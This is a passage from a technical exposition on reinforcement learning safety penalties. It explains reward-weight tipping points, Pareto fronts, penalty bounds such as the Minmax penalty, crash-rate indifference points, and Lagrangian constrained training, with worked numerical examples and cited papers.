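If a policy is best at w = 2 and at w = 4, it is best everywhere in between, because its return is a straight line in w and the convex upper edge can't rise above it there. This need not hold for other parameters. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) vary how heavily low returns count in the score. The best policy again stays the same over whole ranges, but one policy may be best on several separate ranges. They prove a minimum distance over which the best policy can't change, based on how far it is ahead of the alternatives. Such a bound can rule out unnoticed changes between neighbouring test points, which a plain grid of values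 can't do.

### Several weights at once

Most rewards have more than two components. Each unused action still contributes one linear inequality, and together these inequalities define the combinations of weights that leave the current policy optimal. With two weights, each inequality cuts the plane along a straight line, and the policy's interval becomes a polygon. With more weights, it becomes a region with flat sides. In both cases, the tipping points are the boundaries between regions.

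André and Fribourg (2009), in *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms*, compute such regions by starting with a policy that is best at one setting of the parameters and finding inequalities under which it stays best. The method is inverse because an ordinary solver takes the parameters and returns the best policy. The number of inequalities grows with the number of states times the number of actions.

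Their example is a researcher travelling from Paris to Bologna. The fast train to Milan takes 7 hours, but on one day in five a strike stops it and the researcher waits 7 hours for the next one, which may also be on strike. From Milan, the connection to Bologna takes an hour. A night train goes straight to Bologna in 11 hours and never strikes. The fast train is the better choice, with an expected journey of 9.75 hours. Treating the three times as unknowns, the method finds that it remains the better choice as long as

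night train ≥ 1.25 × fast train + connection

With the other times fixed, the connection can take up to 2 hours 15 minutes, a delay of 1 hour 15 minutes. By the same inequality, the fast train (and the wait after a strike) can take up to 8 hours, an hour more than usual.

These limits apply to one change at a time. Suppose the fast train takes 40 minutes longer and the connection 30 minutes longer. Each change is well within its own limit, but together they bring the expected journey to about 11 hours 5 minutes, which makes the night train the better choice. Reward weights interact in the same way. A developer who varies each weight separately and sees no change in behaviour has tested only a few directions, and a small change to several weights at once may still switch the policy.

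### Policies that no weight selects

The Pareto front is the set of policies that can't gain task reward without causing more harm. If the harmful and safe strategies are the only alternatives, the strategy that earns 8 with 0.5 units of harm is on the front. On a graph of task reward against harm, however, it lies below the straight line between the other two, which passes through a task reward of 8.5 at a harm of 0.5. A strategy with that much harm therefore has to earn more than 8.5 to be optimal over any range of weights.

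A sweep can therefore miss a compromise either because the weights it tests are too far apart or because the compromise isn't best at any weight. If the strategy earned 8.6, it would be best between w = 2.8 and w = 3.2, so a sweep at w = 0, 2, 4 and 6 would miss it but a finer one would find it. When it earns 8, even the finest sweep would miss it, and the developer would see the harm rate drop straight from 1 to 0.

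*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models to give varied answers, describes an answer that scores 0.49 on both of two measures. Under every weighting, it loses to an answer that scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. In an example from *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), a paper on fair decision rules, all three policies are on the Pareto front, but maximising a weighted sum finds only two of them.

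Shah and Jeewa (2025) measured the effect in trained agents in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. Their agent steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are farther away, and every step adds a time penalty. The front is concave along its whole length. They trained with 11 weightings, from all weight on time to all weight on treasure, and found only two of the ten trade-offs: the nearest treasure, worth 1 with a time penalty of 1, and the farthest, worth 18.61 with a time penalty of 8.64 (both after discounting). From these figures, the two tie when the weight on time is about 2.3 times the weight on treasure. This is the only tipping point. The submarine goes to the nearest treasure when the ratio is higher and the farthest when it is lower, and never to the eight in between.

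If the agent may act at random, the attainable outcomes form a convex polytope, so every point on the front is optimal for some weight, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for discounted tasks. But a policy that mixes strategies at random can only tie with them at that weight, so a solver need not return it.

Choosing at random between policies can also do better than the compromises that weighted sums miss. One of the missed treasures is worth 1.96 for a time cost of 4.1. A submarine that went to the farthest treasure on about 40 per cent of its trips and to the nearest on the rest would have the same average time cost and bring back about 8.1 on average. Hayes and colleagues cite a general result by Peter Vamplew and colleagues that, if random mixtures are acceptable, mixing policies from the convex coverage set can produce the best policy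 under any score of average outcomes that never penalises an improvement. Mixing can also keep average harm within a stated limit.

Random mixtures are often unacceptable when safety matters. Hayes and colleagues reject any reservoir policy that has some chance of flooding the town below, even if its other outcomes are excellent. They also distinguish the average over many episodes from the outcome of each one. A commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for late days with early ones, but one who is fined for every late arrival can't. Suppose half a unit of harm is a scratched vase and a whole unit is a smashed one. A robot that tosses a coin between the harmful and safe strategies smashes the vase half the time. The partly harmful strategy only scratches it, which may well be worth the lower task reward.

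### Scoring that is not a weighted sum

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way of combining objectives, but other methods can select policies that lie in a dent. Chebyshev scoring (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point that is at least as good as every policy on every measure. It multiplies each of a policy's shortfalls from the ideal by a weight and takes the largest result as the policy's score, so lower scores are better. For example, if the ideal is a task reward of 10 with no harm, and the weights are 1 on the task shortfall and v on harm, a policy's score is the larger of its task shortfall and v times its harm.

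| Strategy | Task shortfall | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 1 | v |
| Partly harmful (earning 8) | 2 | 0.5 | the larger of 2 and 0.5v |
| Safe | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The partly harmful strategy now scores highest for every v between 2 and 6. Tipping points remain, because an agent with three strategies must still switch abruptly between them, but a sweep over v would find this compromise.

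In practice the gains are smaller. With Chebyshev scoring, Shah and Jeewa's agents found three of the ten treasures, one more than with the weighted sum. In a second task, collecting three kinds of object in a four-room building, the weighted sum found three more trade-offs than Chebyshev scoring. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of Chebyshev scoring handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps.

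One likely reason is that most reinforcement learning relies on splitting a return into the reward so far and the best return still to come. Hayes and colleagues explain that this split fails when a nonlinear function scores the outcome of a single episode. The best next action may then depend on how much harm the agent has already caused, which an ordinary policy doesn't track.

Another option is to keep the weighted sum and change the measure of harm. If the penalty applies to the square of the harm in an episode, the partly harmful strategy's 0.5 counts as 0.25, while the harmful strategy's 1 stays at 1. The partly harmful strategy then returns 8 − 0.25w and is best between w ≈ 2.67 and w = 4. Squaring makes sense only if doubling a harm makes it more than twice as bad. When harm builds up over an episode, the agent's state must also include the running total.

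Pareto Q-learning stores a set of undominated outcomes for every state and action instead of using scores. It found nine of the ten treasures. But it keeps these sets in a table, so Shah and Jeewa couldn't run it on the four-room task, which has too many combinations of state and action.

### How many tipping points there can be

Finding one more tipping point in a small task takes little computation, but there may be a great many of them. Suppose each link in a network adds a + xb to a route's total, where a is the travel time, b is the harm and x is the weight on harm. Finding the route with the lowest total is a simple reinforcement learning task with a penalty. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) recounts a result by Carstensen that in some networks with n junctions, the best route changes n^Ω(log n) times as x increases from zero. The exponent grows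 with the size of the network, so the count eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. In general linear programs, the number of changes can even be exponential in the number of variables.

*A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a matching upper limit for shortest routes, so Carstensen's networks are close to the worst case for that problem. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018) proves that ordinary maps, where roads meet only at junctions, can be just as bad. These examples were specially built as worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how many tipping points a typical task has, but they show there is no general guarantee that an exact list will be short enough to compute.

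The search is harder with several weights because there are more boundaries, and the developer has to track regions instead of points on a line. Li and colleagues checked their exact algorithm on tasks with 5 and 8 states and three reward components. They kept the tasks small because the brute-force method they compared it with quickly becomes impractical as tasks grow.

For larger problems, developers replace the exact solver with deep reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) does this, using Optimistic Linear Support to choose weights for training policies that run an electricity network. The corner weights are then where the trained policies' lines cross. If training fails to find a policy, its line is missing, and noise in the measured returns moves every crossing. Each computed tipping point is therefore an estimate that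 needs checking with repeated runs.

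## How large a penalty must be: bounds and safety margins

A developer who cannot list every tipping point can still look for a weight that lies above all of them. The basic rule is that the penalty must exceed the most that harm can gain. In the running example the safe strategy earns 7 and causes no harm, so it is the best choice as long as T − wH is below 7 for every other strategy. For strategies that cause harm, this means

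w > (T − 7)/H

The penalty weight must exceed the largest gain per unit of harm that any strategy achieves. This ratio can be large even when the gain itself is small.

| Strategy | T | H | Weight needed | Return at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harmful strategy | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Better exploit | 12 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Minor exploit | 7.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 7.3 |

A developer who knows only the first of these would think w = 4 safe by a margin of 1 (or a ratio of 4 to 3), but it fails once the agent finds the strategy worth 12, which returns 8 against the safe strategy's 7. The minor exploit gains only half a unit, but it needs the largest penalty weight of the three because it does so little harm. A developer might reasonably decide to accept it.

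At w = 4, the safe strategy stays best unless some strategy with one unit of harm earns more than 11. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how much more than 10 an agent could earn.

### Exploits that nobody has found

Suppose that the task reward is at most 1 per step and an episode lasts 20 steps. No strategy can then earn more than 20, including strategies nobody has thought of. If the safe strategy earns 7 and every harmful strategy causes at least one unit of harm, any penalty weight above 20 − 7 = 13 is enough to make the safe strategy score higher than every harmful one. If the episode lasts 40 steps and the safe strategy still earns 7, any weight above 33 is enough. If the least harmful of the harmful strategies causes only a tenth of a unit, these thresholds rise to 130 for 20 steps and 330 for 40.

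The bound fails if harm can be arbitrarily small. In the earlier example of a vehicle that chose its own speed, the vehicle caused 5/w² units of harm at its best speed. This harm is above zero for every finite weight w, so no finite weight makes the vehicle harmless.

The necessary weight also depends on the units of reward and harm. Multiplying all the task rewards by 10 multiplies the weight by 10, and recording each accident as half a unit of harm instead of one doubles it. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent had to explore a grid widely without falling into holes. When the researchers assigned less harm to each fall, they needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar results. A weight copied from another project therefore means little without the scales of its reward and harm measure.

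### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty in *ROSARL* as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policy safe whatever the task rewards are. A policy is "safe" here if it reaches unsafe states as rarely as the environment allows, so a safe policy may still reach them sometimes. They consider tasks in which reaching an unsafe state ends the episode.

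The work first appeared in 2023 with a single formula for the threshold:

penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D/C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step. The diameter D is the longest average time that a policy can take to end the episode, excluding policies that might never end it. The controllability C is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

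The formula follows from the basic rule. Over at most D steps, one policy can earn at most (R_max − R_min) × D more reward than another. If it is also the riskier policy, its probability of an unsafe ending is higher by at least C, so its expected loss from the penalty is larger by at least C times the penalty. When the penalty is above the threshold, this extra loss is larger than any possible gain in reward.

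This argument holds only if zero lies between R_min and R_max. If every step gives a reward of −1, the range is zero and the formula gives a threshold of zero. But an agent ten steps from its goal and one step from lava would save nine steps by jumping into the lava, so the penalty for lava must be well above zero to deter it.

Their chain-walk example has the same kind of shortcut. Each step gives a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. Going to the goal returns −2. Entering the unsafe state returns the reward the designer assigned to it, so the best policy switches when that reward passes −2. With rewards between −1 and 0, D = 2 and C = 1, the formula also gives a penalty of 2.

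Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained agents in a gridworld with lava, comparing fixed lava rewards between −5 and 0 with a penalty that the agent estimated as it learned. When the penalty was too small, agents learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early. The estimated penalty balanced failures and learning time well.

In a slippery version of the grid, the agent sometimes moved at random. Without slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough. With more slipping, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often, because it started right beside the lava and no penalty could change its starting position.

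Randomness raises the threshold by making C smaller. Suppose two routes past the lava have failure risks of 10 per cent and 10.1 per cent, so C is at most 0.001. With D = 50 and task rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a threshold of at least 50,000. Most of that penalty is needed to make the agent prefer the slightly safer route even when the riskier one earns the maximum reward at every step and the safer one earns nothing.

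### Whether smaller penalties are always unsafe

The 2023 theorem stated that any penalty above the threshold makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards in the range, and any penalty below it makes the optimal policy unsafe for all of them.

The second half is false as stated, because a penalty below the threshold can still produce a safe policy. For example, if an agent is one step from a goal worth 1 and one step from lava, with task rewards between 0 and 1, then D and C are both 1, so the threshold is 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent gets 1 from the goal and −0.5 from the lava, so it goes to the goal. It would do the same with no penalty, because this task gives it no reason to enter the lava.

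A smaller penalty is therefore unsafe at most for the worst task rewards in the range. A penalty below the formula's threshold may be safe even for those, because the longest episode and the smallest difference in risk may belong to different parts of the environment, so no single choice of policy combines them.

The 2024 version of *ROSARL* drops the exact formula. It places the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound, both of which depend on D and C. It also reports that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A later paper from the same group states no exact threshold in its abstract and proposes a rule of thumb, discussed below.

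*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the required penalty depends on the task reward. Its example is a simulation of a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. The satellite had the same target position under all three rewards tested. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit at rest, any positive penalty was enough. The other two rewards were more typical, of the sort designers use to speed up learning. One gave 1 for being near the target position at any speed, and required a penalty of 111. The other subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster, and required a penalty of 136.

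The reward for position needed a large penalty because it also rewarded states in which a crash was already certain. Subtracting points for speed had a similar effect because it made some safe states score worse than states in which a crash was certain. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that designers who have some idea which states still allow the system to avoid failure place positive rewards in those states and negative rewards elsewhere.

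### How far ahead a violation becomes unavoidable

Harm often becomes certain before it happens. A car travelling too fast towards a pedestrian may already be unable to stop in time when the collision is still several seconds away. The agent collects ordinary rewards during those seconds, and discounting shrinks the penalty more the further away the collision is.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, turn this into a bound. They assume that once a violation is unavoidable, it happens within H steps whatever the agent does. From the violation onwards, the agent pays a penalty c at every step for ever. The calculation compares the two extremes:

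1. An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps before it starts paying c. Its discounted return is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − cγ^H]/(1 − γ).
2. An agent that stays safe can earn at least r_min per step for ever, a return of r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The second return is certain to exceed the first if

c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The agent incurs the penalty c at every step from the violation onward, so the total penalty is larger than c. It is equivalent to a single penalty of c/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives the following values.

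| γ | c for H = 10 | As a single payment | c for H = 100 | As a single payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 10.1 | 0.105 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 37,648 | about 376,000 |

At γ = 0.999, the single penalty needs to be only slightly larger than H, the most reward the agent could collect before the violation. At γ = 0.9, it must be far larger, because the agent values a penalty 100 steps away at less than a thirty-thousandth of its size.

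The required penalty also depends on the range of rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 1 at γ = 0.99, the one-time penalties increase to about 121 for H = 10 and 446 for H = 100. This is because, in the worst case, a policy that stays safe receives −1 at every step for ever, and the penalty has to be worse than that.

Massiani and colleagues also find that the necessary penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf gets a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. With a discounting time of 1, their formula gives a necessary penalty of 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 295 if it takes 5 and about 43,900 if it takes 10. For a fall of 1 unit, raising the discounting time from 0.2 to 2 lowers the necessary penalty from 59 to 4.3, but raising it further to 10 increases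 the penalty to 5.4, because an agent with a longer horizon also gives more weight to the losses from crossing the shelf.

They suggest penalising the earlier of two linked failures. If a designer can recognise when the car can no longer stop, and applies the penalty then, H is zero. The bound for rewards between 0 and 1 also falls to zero, so any positive penalty is enough.

Both results assume that the agent's actions have certain outcomes. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes, which tries to separate actions whose unavoidable risk is below some limit p from actions at or above it. For rewards between 0 and 1, it requires

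c × (qγ^H − p) > 1 − qγ^H

where q is a lower limit on the chance that an action on the wrong side of p leads to a violation within H steps. By their own definitions q cannot exceed p. The left side is therefore never positive for a positive c, while the right side always is, so no penalty meets the condition. This is more than a slip in the algebra. With p at 10 per cent, one action may carry a risk of 9.99 per cent and another 10 per cent, and no fixed penalty can outweigh every possible gain across a gap that may be as small as anyone likes. The Minmax formula avoids the problem by dividing by C, the smallest gap that actually occurs.

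### When the agent acts partly at random

The bounds also assume that the agent always takes the best action. With the bonus for acting at random mentioned earlier, even the optimal policy gives every action some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty can still bring this policy within any chosen tolerance δ of safety. Without the bonus, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe.

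In the two-strategy example, suppose that the agent chooses a strategy once per episode and that the bonus is α times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. It then picks the harmful strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^((w − 3)/α))

With α = 1, an agent at w = 4 is above the tipping point but still chooses harm in 27 per cent of episodes. At w = 10 it does so in fewer than one episode in a thousand, and at about w = 16.8 in one in a million. A larger margin therefore makes this kind of agent cause harm less often, whereas an exact optimiser behaves the same way at every weight above 3.

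### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

Tasks such as driving always carry some risk of harm, so the designer has to decide how much is acceptable. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* uses indifference points to translate a reward function into a crash rate, which most people can judge better than a penalty in points.

The method needs three outcomes: a certain one, such as leaving the car parked, and a good and a bad result of taking the risk, here a successful trip and a crash halfway. The calculation finds the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The crashed car also covers half a trip, so

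kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Suppose that a 1 km trip returns 3 if it succeeds and −1 if it ends in a crash, and that staying parked returns 0. A designer might think these values are cautious, since a crash loses points and a successful trip gains them. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 3p = 1 − p, so p = 0.25. That is one successful trip for every three crashes, or 0.83 km per crash. A car that crashes less often than that gets a higher expected return by driving than by staying parked.

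The return from a crash would have to be about −300,000 to move the indifference point to one crash per 100,000 km. The weight has to be so large because the acceptable risk is so small, and a designer who picked round numbers would probably never choose one that large.

The seven published reward functions that ranked a crash above staying parked have no indifference point, because driving scores higher even if every trip ends in a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* leaves discounting out of its calculations, although most of the systems used it in training, so the calculations describe the stated objective and not exactly what the agents optimised.

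Comparing against a parked car is also a weak test. Suppose hurrying through traffic lights gains a car 0.1 reward per trip but adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash. The crash penalty must exceed 1,000 for hurrying to lower the expected reward. A reward function can therefore pass the test against the parked car and still favour reckless driving over careful driving.

### What a large penalty costs

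Massiani and colleagues prove that, for exactly optimal agents that can avoid failure altogether, every penalty above their threshold gives policies that are safe and the best among safe ones. Raising the penalty further therefore does not worsen these agents' performance. The guarantee does not cover agents that are still learning, or tasks in which some risk is unavoidable.

The driving example shows what can happen during learning. Let w be the number of points that a crash loses and q the probability that the car crashes on a trip. Driving beats staying parked only if

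w < 3(1 − q)/q

Driving beats parking only if the crash penalty is below 3 for a beginner that crashes on half its trips, or below 297 once it crashes on one trip in a hundred. A penalty of 300,000 would be about right for a driver that crashes once in 100,000 trips, but it makes parking the best choice for any agent that crashes more often, and an agent that stops driving also stops improving.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges this trap and suggests starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the crash penalty gradually to its true value. The second method deliberately makes early training less safe, so it is better suited to simulation than to public roads.

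Other experiments have found milder versions of the same problem. In the *ROSARL* chain-walk, learning took longer under very large penalties. Thomas and colleagues tried several fixed penalties on simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer falls, but the robots were slower to learn to earn reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes one likely mechanism. An agent crossing a grid with water was penalised for early failures, came to overestimate the risk of every state, including the safe ones, and settled on an overcautious policy. Another agent, which also received information about each state's safety, learned to tell safe states from unsafe ones and found the best policy.

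Large penalties also make learning harder. If a crash carries a penalty of 300,000 points, an error of just 1 in 100,000 in the estimated crash probability changes the estimated return by 3, the entire value of a successful trip. The agent would need a huge number of trips to tell a good route from a bad one. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems for similar reasons, and expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. They also leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values, because changing its estimate for an unsafe state can also change its estimates for safe ones.

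Where some harm is unavoidable, a heavy enough penalty makes even a perfect optimiser do nothing, as in the earlier example of standing still. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which concerns training language models under a limit on worst-case cost, studies what happens as the penalty grows without limit. The optimal policy meets the limit almost surely provided that some policy can meet it with a finite expected return. If none can, every policy receives an infinitely bad score, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. A designer should therefore check that an acceptable policy exists before raising the penalty again. (A detector that sometimes flags harmless actions creates a further cost, which a later section discusses.)

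### Worst-case bounds and estimated margins

Worst-case bounds cover exploits that nobody has found, but they can be far too large. In the running example, the known tipping point is 3, while the bound from the maximum reward over 20 steps is 13. The Minmax and horizon bounds also depend on quantities that developers rarely know, such as the smallest difference in risk between two policies or the longest time an agent can delay an inevitable failure.

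The alternative is to estimate the penalty from the agent's experience. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as its penalty. This method adds no setting to tune and works with any standard algorithm. In experiments, it produced safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. In the earlier *ROSARL* experiments, a learned penalty also greatly reduced collisions in a hard navigation task, where two methods with an explicit limit on harm still failed fairly often with the limit set to zero. The agent with the learned penalty earned less task reward.

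The results are encouraging, but the rule can still give too small a penalty. Suppose the estimated values run from 0 to 10, so the penalty is 10. If a risky route gains 2 but raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, it adds only 1 to the expected penalty and is still worth taking. Deterring it would need a penalty above 20.

Thomas and colleagues recalculate their penalty from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, so it increases when the agent finds a way to earn more. This is better than a fixed weight, but the penalty increases only after the agent has found the exploit. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that designers usually pick the penalty by rule of thumb or let the algorithm adjust it, and that neither guarantees an optimal policy without violations. The paper adds a planner that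 enforces the constraints directly while the robot moves, so safety does not depend on the penalty alone.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, address undiscovered exploits by changing what the agent believes. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that an untried action would bring a large loss, −L. Suppose the agent has been earning 0.9 and believes a new scheme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that loss. The scheme can increase its reward by at most 0.1, so for a single decision any L above 99 deters the agent, even if the developer doesn't know what the scheme is. Because the same caution would rule out harmless innovations, the design includes a trusted mentor who guides some of the agent's exploration and takes over when the agent's predicted value falls too low.

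A developer can also reduce what an exploit could earn. If the developer caps the task reward in the running example at 8 per episode, the strategy worth 10 and the undiscovered one worth 12 both earn 8. A weight just above 1 is then enough to deter any strategy that causes at least one unit of harm, and w = 4 leaves a margin of 3 that no newly discovered strategy can remove. The drawback is that the agent has no incentive to do honest work worth more than 8. For many tasks, the cap still seems better than a penalty of 13, because the smaller numbers are easier to learn from and the guarantee does not depend on the length of the episode.

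## Letting a constraint set the weight

A warehouse operator might accept one scraped shelf per thousand trips without knowing how many points the robot should lose for each scrape. In such cases, the developer can set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm find the weight.

The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a measure of harm and a limit d, and the agent's problem becomes

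maximise T(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

where T is again the expected task reward and H the harm rate.

Suppose the limit is an average of 0.3 units of harm per episode, and the agent has the two strategies from the running example: a harmful one (T = 10, H = 1) and a safe one (T = 7, H = 0). If it uses the harmful strategy in a fraction p of episodes, it earns 7 + 3p and causes p units of harm per episode on average. The best it can do within the limit is p = 0.3, which earns 7.9.

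### From a limit to a weight

The Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = T(π) − λ × (H(π) − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. Since λd is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises L also maximises T − λH. The multiplier is therefore the same as the reward weight w, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find this policy.

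Any policy that respects the limit has an H − d of zero or less, so its L is at least as large as its T. The highest L at any given λ is therefore an upper bound on the best task reward within the limit, and the right multiplier is the λ that makes this bound lowest. In the example, L is 10 − 0.7λ for the harmful strategy and 7 + 0.3λ for the safe one. The larger of the two is smallest where they cross, at λ = 3, where both equal 7.9.

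The multiplier also measures how much more reward the agent can earn per unit of extra permitted harm. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would let it earn 8.2 instead of 7.9, a gain of 3 per unit.

If the partly harmful strategy (T = 9, H = 0.5) is also available, the agent does best by using it in 60 per cent of episodes and the safe strategy in the rest. This mix causes 0.3 units of harm and earns 8.2. The multiplier is 4, the weight at which those two strategies tie.

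In both cases the correct multiplier is a tipping point because the limit of 0.3 falls between the harm rates of the available strategies. The agent has to mix two of them, and mixing is optimal only if both earn the same penalised return. With three strategies, the correct multiplier is 4 for every limit between 0 and 0.5, and 2 for every limit between 0.5 and 1. If the limit is exactly 0.5, the partly harmful strategy meets it without mixing, and every multiplier from 2 to 4 works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through a different small task and also finds the best multiplier exactly where the best policy switches.

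Therefore, no fixed weight can pick out the required mixture, and the safety margin is zero by construction. In the two-strategy example, all mixtures score equally at a weight of 3, so an exact optimiser could choose any of them, including the one that causes harm in every episode. At any other weight, it uses only one strategy.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

In practice the algorithm starts with a guess and corrects it after each round of training:

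new λ = max(0, λ + η × (H − d))

Here H is the harm measured in the latest round and η is a step size. The weight rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this approach is often the most practical way to train constrained policies.

An adjustable weight has a clear advantage over a fixed one when the agent discovers a better exploit. In the earlier case of an exploit worth 12, a fixed weight of 4 fails, but the update would keep raising λ until harm fell. This works only while updates continue, and the agent causes harm in the meantime.

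Suppose that η = 1 and that the agent finds the exact best strategy for the current multiplier in every round. If the multiplier starts at 2.75, the two-strategy example runs as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | Strategy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | harmful | 1 |
| 2 | 3.45 | safe | 0 |
| 3 | 3.15 | safe | 0 |
| 4 | 2.85 | harmful | 1 |
| 5 | 3.55 | safe | 0 |
| 6 | 3.25 | safe | 0 |
| 7 | 2.95 | harmful | 1 |
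| 8 | 3.65 | safe | 0 |
| 9 | 3.35 | safe | 0 |
| 10 | 3.05 | safe | 0 |

After round 10 the multiplier is back at 2.75 and the cycle repeats. The agent causes harm in three rounds out of ten and earns 7.9 on average, exactly as the limit requires, but it doesn't use the right policy in any single round. A developer who stops training after round 7 deploys an agent that causes harm in every episode.

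Smaller steps don't stop the switching. With η = 0.1, the multiplier settles between about 2.97 and 3.07, which looks like convergence on a graph, but the agent still switches completely between harmful and safe behaviour. Smaller steps also slow the start. From λ = 0, the agent would cause harm for 43 rounds before the multiplier passed 3.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. An agent moves between three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and as much time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the permitted moves solves the task. But maximising a weighted sum of the rewards makes the agent either avoid the two regions as much as it can or stay in one of them forever, except when both weights equal 1 and every policy scores the same.

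They propose to accept the switching and use it. Their agent receives the multipliers as an extra input, learns a good policy for each value, and keeps updating the multipliers after deployment. They prove that, if some policy meets the requirements with some margin, the agent's long-run averages meet them with probability one, and that its average reward is close to optimal when the step size is small. In a larger patrol task with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements. If the requirement were a limit on harm, though, the deployed agent would by design alternate between periods of harmful and harmless behaviour.

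A fixed weight can also select the mixture if the agent receives the bonus for acting at random described in the previous section. With the bonus at a strength of 1, the agent chooses harm in 30 per cent of episodes when the weight is about 3.85. At a strength of 0.1, the weight that gives this share is about 3.08, and an error of 0.1 in either direction changes the share to 14 or 54 per cent.

### The zero duality gap

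The derivation of λ relied on the lowest upper bound equalling the best reward within the limit. The difference between the two, called the duality gap, isn't always zero. If the agent in the two-strategy example had to use the same strategy in every episode, the best it could earn within the limit would be 7, while the lowest upper bound would still be 7.9.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and harms per step are bounded, the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, and some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

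The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, like the variables of the linear program described earlier. Any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies can be achieved by some third policy. Task reward and harm are both sums over visits, so the third policy's T and H are the same weighted averages of the first two policies' T and H. The best attainable reward, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve. At any chosen limit, a straight line can touch this curve without dipping below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

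A neural network can't represent every policy, so the result holds only approximately for networks. Paternain and colleagues show that the remaining gap is at most proportional to the network's error in reproducing action probabilities, and that it grows as the discount factor approaches 1. They tested this on a gridworld with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively disappeared with an exact solver and grew as they made the policy's representation coarser. With a very coarse representation, the agent couldn't learn the task.

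They acknowledge that many networks in use don't meet the assumption, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a single distribution over actions. A steering policy that needs a mixture, such as passing an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, can't produce it with one mean, which would lie in the middle.

The theorem also fails when the agent must meet the limit in the worst case across several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* gives an example where the gap is zero if the transition probabilities are known exactly, but positive if they are known only to lie in a range.

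Even a gap of exactly zero means only that the optimal values match. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the policies that maximise L at the correct multiplier include the one the developer wants but can include many others, and in the patrol task they include every policy.

### Oscillation and how to damp it

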